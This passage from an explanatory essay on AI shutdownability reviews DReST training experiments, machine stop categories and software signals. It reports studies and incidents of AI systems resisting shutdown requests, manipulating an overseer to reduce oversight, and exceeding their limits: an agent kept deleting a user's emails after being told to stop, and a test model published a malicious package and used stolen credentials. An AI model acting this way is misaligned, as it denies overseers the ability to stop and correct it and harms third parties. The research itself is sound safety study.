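
Neutrality = −(sum over lengths of p × log₂ p), where p is the probability of the length

Both formulas use the expected value of the coins, discounted for time. The Neutrality score is the Shannon entropy of the agent's choice of length, a standard measure of randomness. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. The score measures how much the agent randomizes between lengths, but doesn't measure whether it would also refuse to give anything up to get a particular length.

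Thornley and colleagues reject making an agent prefer shorter trajectories as a way to stop it from delaying shutdown, because such an agent might try to hasten its own shutdown, for example by misbehaving on purpose.

### Experiments in gridworlds

In the main example of Thornley and colleagues' paper, later published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, an agent moves around a small grid with walls and three coins. The run ends after four steps unless the agent enters a cell with a shutdown-delay button, which adds four more. The most valuable coin it can reach is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. Thornley and colleagues used REINFORCE with a table of action probabilities to train ten agents with DReST and ten "default" agents whose reward was only the value of the coins. Each agent played 131,072 mini-episodes.

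Default agents almost always pressed the button. DReST agents pressed it about half the time and then collected the best coin for the resulting trajectory length. They took about as many mini-episodes as default agents to learn to collect coins well.

Q-learning, which suited safe interruptibility, is unsuitable here because its standard version can't learn to choose at random.

Developers of a more capable agent may not know m, the most it could achieve at each length. Thornley and colleagues tested this case by leaving m out and making one coin worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as neither coin was worth more than ten times the other. This is a weak standard, since an agent can score 0.5 while choosing the same length 89% of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that a biased choice is still random, and that an agent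 willing to let a biased coin toss decide its length has no reason to give anything up to bias the toss further.

Each of these agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 gridworlds and tested them on 200 with designs not used in training. They used two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, and trained five agents for each combination of algorithm and reward.

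| Agent | Tested on | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, default | Training grid | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| REINFORCE, DReST | Training grid | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| PPO, default | New grids | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| PPO, DReST | New grids | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C, default | New grids | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| A2C, DReST | New grids | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The DReST agents were more useful than default agents on new grids, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. Default agents did better on the training grids, so they may have memorized more. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting at random made the DReST agents overfit less. The results are good evidence that DReST agents still choose lengths at random in new layouts of a familiar task. The experiments don't test whether an agent would give something up for a longer run, because pressing the button in these grids always leads to a longer run.

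### Experiments with language models

Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the coin problem. Each described a coin the model could reach in time, a more valuable coin it could reach only by pressing a delay button, and five possible plans. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, a model trained on the default reward always pressed the button and took the better coin. In the reported breakdown, the DReST model chose that plan 436 times, the best short plan 564 times, and a wasteful plan zero times.

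The models then received 100 prompts in which they could influence a human overseer to reduce oversight. Doing so raised the expected reward but lowered the reward at each trajectory length, so a neutral agent would never do it. The default model did it 91% of the time and the DReST model 47% of the time. That is a large reduction, but a model that had learned to pick randomly between two attractive options would also do it about half the time, so this result alone can't distinguish neutrality from a habit of choosing at random.

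The *Towards shutdownable agents* post reports revised experiments that address this problem. They used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training prompts from 40 families of tasks. The test had 500 prompts in which a model could give something up to make a longer run more likely, although every outcome in its training prompts was certain.

| Model | Probability of paying to influence shutdown | Share of prompts on which paying is the likeliest choice |
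|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before DReST | 0.62 | 59% |
| Qwen, after DReST | 0.30 | 1% |
| Llama, before DReST | 0.42 | 53% |
| Llama, after DReST | 0.23 | 0% |

A mere habit of randomizing would have moved both models' probabilities toward 0.5. Qwen's went past 0.5, and Llama's started below 0.5 and fell further. This is the best evidence so far for the step from random choice to neutrality. Still, the theory predicts a probability of 0, and a model that chose according to these probabilities would make a sacrifice to influence its shutdown in roughly a quarter of cases.

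The controls suggest that the two models learned different things. When influencing shutdown gave a better result at every trajectory length, Qwen favored it, as a neutral agent should, but Llama remained reluctant. Llama may have acquired a general aversion to influencing shutdown, and Thornley thought developers couldn't verify how far such an aversion reaches.

### Coins left behind

Thorstad points out that Cullen and colleagues measure performance relative to the length of a history. Suppose an agent can run for 2 steps or 5 and collects one coin per step. An agent that always picks the longer run collects 5 coins, while a neutral agent, which picks each length half the time, collects 3.5 on average. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects every coin available at the length it chose, but the neutral agent collects 30% fewer coins on average.

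The same loss occurs in the experiments. In Cullen and colleagues' example grid, the best coin is worth 2 in a short run and 4 in a long one, so a perfectly useful and neutral agent collects 3 on average, compared with 4 for an agent that always presses the button. The "shutdownability tax" that Thornley and colleagues call small is the extra training an agent needs, and it doesn't include the lost coins.

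They chose the score deliberately. If Usefulness were the total value of coins collected, an agent would have to choose the longer run every time to get the highest score. Thornley and colleagues want agents to collect more coins, but not by violating POST, because an agent that prefers longer runs might resist shutdown. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their score differs from ordinary usefulness. They expect the difference to matter less outside such grids, where an agent that satisfies Neutrality+ wouldn't pick the length of its run at random and would work as if its chances of shutdown were fixed. They plan to test this by training agents to satisfy Neutrality+ and counting everything the agents achieve, however long the run.

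## How machines and software agents are stopped in practice

An encoding based on trajectory length needs a definite moment at which the agent stops, but real stops often lack one. A machine can keep moving after somebody cuts its power, and an operator can resume a suspended program from where it left off.

### Three ways to stop a machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power supply of the actuators, the parts that make a machine move. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* give matching definitions of the categories.

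| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the actuators | Warehouse robot holding a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Without control | Cut immediately | May drop the pallet |
| 1 | Under control | Cut once the machine has stopped | Can lower the pallet before losing power |
| 2 | Under control | Stays on | Can go on holding the pallet |

According to *Stop Category*, a reference page by the sensor maker wenglor, operators may use stop categories 0 and 1 in case of danger, and category 2 only to change the machine's operating mode.

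A category 0 stop resembles the null policy, because the robot does nothing from then on while the warehouse keeps running. A category 1 stop resembles first following the fixed stopping policy that raised the value of complying from −7.29 to 0, then switching to the null policy. A category 2 stop is closest to Orseau and Armstrong's override, in which the robot holds still and can resume at any time.

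These definitions don't require switching off the computer that chooses the robot's actions. After a category 0 stop, the computer may still receive sensor data and send commands to motors that have no power. A model in which the agent ceases to exist at shutdown, such as one that interprets AIXI's missing probability as death, describes this robot badly, but it better describes a program that an operating system has killed.

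### Asking, killing and suspending

An operating system controls a running program (a process) by sending it signals. The GNU C Library manual describes the signal SIGTERM as the normal way to ask a program politely to end. The program can save its work and delete its temporary files before exiting, or it can ignore the signal. SIGKILL ends the process without letting it save, clean up or refuse. SIGSTOP suspends the process, and SIGCONT lets it continue. Debian's copy of the Linux manual specifies that no program can catch, block or ignore SIGKILL or SIGSTOP.

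SIGTERM requests a shutdown, which the program can carry out or ignore. SIGKILL forces the shutdown regardless of what the program would have done. A process suspended by SIGSTOP takes no steps, so it cannot detect the pause unless it later checks a clock. AIXI likewise cannot detect being paused.

Asking a software agent to stop is different from killing its processes, as Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, found in early 2026. She had told OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that the agent started deleting emails anyway and continued after she had twice told it to stop. She then ran to the computer and killed the processes. The OECD's incident record, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the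 number of deleted emails in the hundreds.

Commenters suggested that the agent had lost her original instruction when its software compressed a long conversation. They also told her that OpenClaw has hard-coded handling for a plain "stop" message. If so, whether a request to stop works can depend on which part of the system processes it. A model with a single agent and a single button does not represent this dependence.

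What a program can do after a restart depends on what state survived. A suspended process still has everything in its memory. A process that receives SIGTERM can save its state before exiting and reload it later, but one that receives SIGKILL can reload only what it had already saved.

Much of a language-model agent's working state is the record of its conversation. *ShutdownMod* resumed recorded developer sessions from their saved histories, not necessarily with the models that wrote the earlier messages. Somebody could therefore shut an agent down, keep the record and continue the work weeks later with a different model. Under the trajectory-length encoding, the modeler has to decide whether the continued work is part of the same trajectory.

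### A script that switches the model off

Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who asked thirteen language models to solve a series of math problems. The models ran a command to get each new problem. Partway through, they learned that running it again would start a script to shut them down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

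This setup resembles a decision process in which shutdown ends the episode. The task is to solve problems, which a model can't do once it is shut down, and the instructions attached no benefit to stopping. Thorstad similarly finds the high rates unsurprising because the models had no information suggesting that shutdown would do more than interrupt their task.

When the experimenters changed the instructions to request compliance with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when they clarified that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

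Thorstad reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team removed the remaining resistance in the three models it tested by also telling them that complying meant continuing to run the command for the next problem. The models still complied when they learned that a more capable system would replace them. The result doesn't settle the hardest case, Grok 4, which the team did not test.

The changes in wording showed the models how much stopping mattered compared with the task, roughly as changing r, the reward for being off, did for the warehouse robot. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can put an assigned task ahead of a stop, but weak evidence that it has a lasting preference for staying on. Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which resistance caused no significant harm. Even so, clear instructions help only if somebody writes them before the conflict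 arises.

### A reply that counts as a stop

*ShutdownMod* uses recordings of ordinary work instead of a specially built task. The experimenters cut a recording off, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to respond. The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. Seven models received six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 tests.

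Non-compliance was rare overall, at 0.8% and 3.6% on two sets of coding tasks and 1.4% on the developer sessions. Some individual rates were much higher. In the developer sessions, Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 18.2% of plain requests to stop. In the same sessions, 60.8% of all non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and received confirmation that the request was genuine.

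Some models responded to a request to stop by trying to finish quickly. One kind of request included a warning that the model had used 95% of its token budget and an instruction to terminate immediately. After one such request, Kimi K3 planned to finish its fix before the budget ran out. This resembles the behavior of the agents that learned to make the most of their last steps when they could observe a time limit, although Kimi K3 had been told to stop immediately.

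In a separate set of tests, the experimenters removed the signature check. They also hid shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read while working. The right response to these hidden requests was to carry on with the work.

| Model, without a signature check | Did not comply with a genuine request | Stopped because of a hidden request |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
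| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |

Models that obeyed genuine requests more readily also tended to obey fake ones. With only 32 hidden requests per model, the exact ranking is unreliable, but the difference between Gemini and Qwen is too large to be chance. Most encodings leave out fake requests because they treat every button press as the operator's. To include them, a modeler would have to hide the sender's identity from the agent and let the agent infer it.

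*ShutdownMod* uses a model's reply to judge whether it stopped. The experimenters blocked any task commands the models proposed, and they note that a reply agreeing to terminate "does not establish a lasting process shutdown". In Carey and Everitt's causal diagram, the test measures the agent's decision to obey, D₂, not the shutdown event, S. It also ignores what happens before the request, so an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score.

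Models may also behave differently if they detect a test. Two other language models rated how likely the sessions and tasks were to be evaluations. The developer sessions scored 0.79 on average, compared with 0.95 and 0.98 for the coding tasks. The low rates on the coding tasks are therefore weaker evidence of how the models behave outside tests.

### Stops take time

Real stops take time, can be partial or reversed, and can leave effects that continue afterward. A machine may keep moving even after its power is cut. Schneider Electric's *Definitions*, from the manual for a motor drive, warns people to stay out of the zone of operation while the machine coasts down.

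Software systems often build in a delay before forcing a program to stop. Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many computers, normally asks a program to end, waits 30 seconds and then kills whatever is still running, as Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* explains. If the service managing the stop restarts during the wait, the 30 seconds start over.

A grace period can change whether the warehouse robot resists. Suppose that it can go on working for 30 steps after the request before it loses power. The value of complying, discounted to step 0, is then

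9 × (1 − 0.9³⁰) ≈ 8.6

This is more than the 7 for blocking, so the robot doesn't block. Any grace period of at least 15 steps has this effect. But the robot also ignores the request until the last moment, which doesn't help an operator whose pallets are going to the wrong customers.

### Stops can be partial

A program in Kubernetes may have several parts, called containers, that receive the request to stop at different times and in no fixed order. If there are three containers, each either on or off, there are eight possible combinations. Six of these have some containers on and others off, and the modeler has to decide which of the six count as shutdown. The model can show that choice by using a set of safe states instead of a single "off" state, which would hide it.

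Operators may not be able to stop one agent without stopping the others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 AI agents and found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of them. It found none for four agents that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only options are to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so some may have undocumented controls.

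An operator who can only stop everything at once has more to lose from each stop and may wait longer before stopping. In the off-switch game, this would lower the payoff for being off, so the robot would stop deferring at a lower rate of human error.

### Stops can be reversed

Some restarts need a person. Under NFPA 79, an American standard for industrial machinery, a machine must return to its initial state after a category 0 stop, as Control Design explains. Kubernetes automatically kills a container that fails a check that it is still running properly, then restarts it if a preset policy allows. After repeated failures, the delay before a restart normally grows from ten seconds to as much as five minutes. One kind of restart replaces every process but keeps the stored data and the network address.

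A container waiting to restart looks to an observer like a robot playing dead in Gunter and colleagues' model, although the program inside it may have no information about the restart policy.

### Stops leave effects running

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a security test of its model Claude Mythos 5. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Mythos 5 concluded that PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, was part of the simulation, so it published a malicious package there. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it.

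One of those systems belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package copied the company's login credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. PyPI's security software removed the package. Anthropic discovered the incident later, while reviewing 141,006 test runs.

Nobody had asked the model to stop, so this was not a case of shutdown resistance, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own. Switching the model off as soon as the package appeared would not have taken the package down because, like the warehouse conveyor, the package no longer depended on the agent that had started it. Removing the package from the registry would not have deleted the copies that other systems had already downloaded.

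A modeler could define the safe states so that the agent counts as shut down only once no such package is running. The state would then have to record what was happening on those 15 systems. When the model published the package, it had no information that the security company existed, and the people running the test didn't know that the model could reach the internet.
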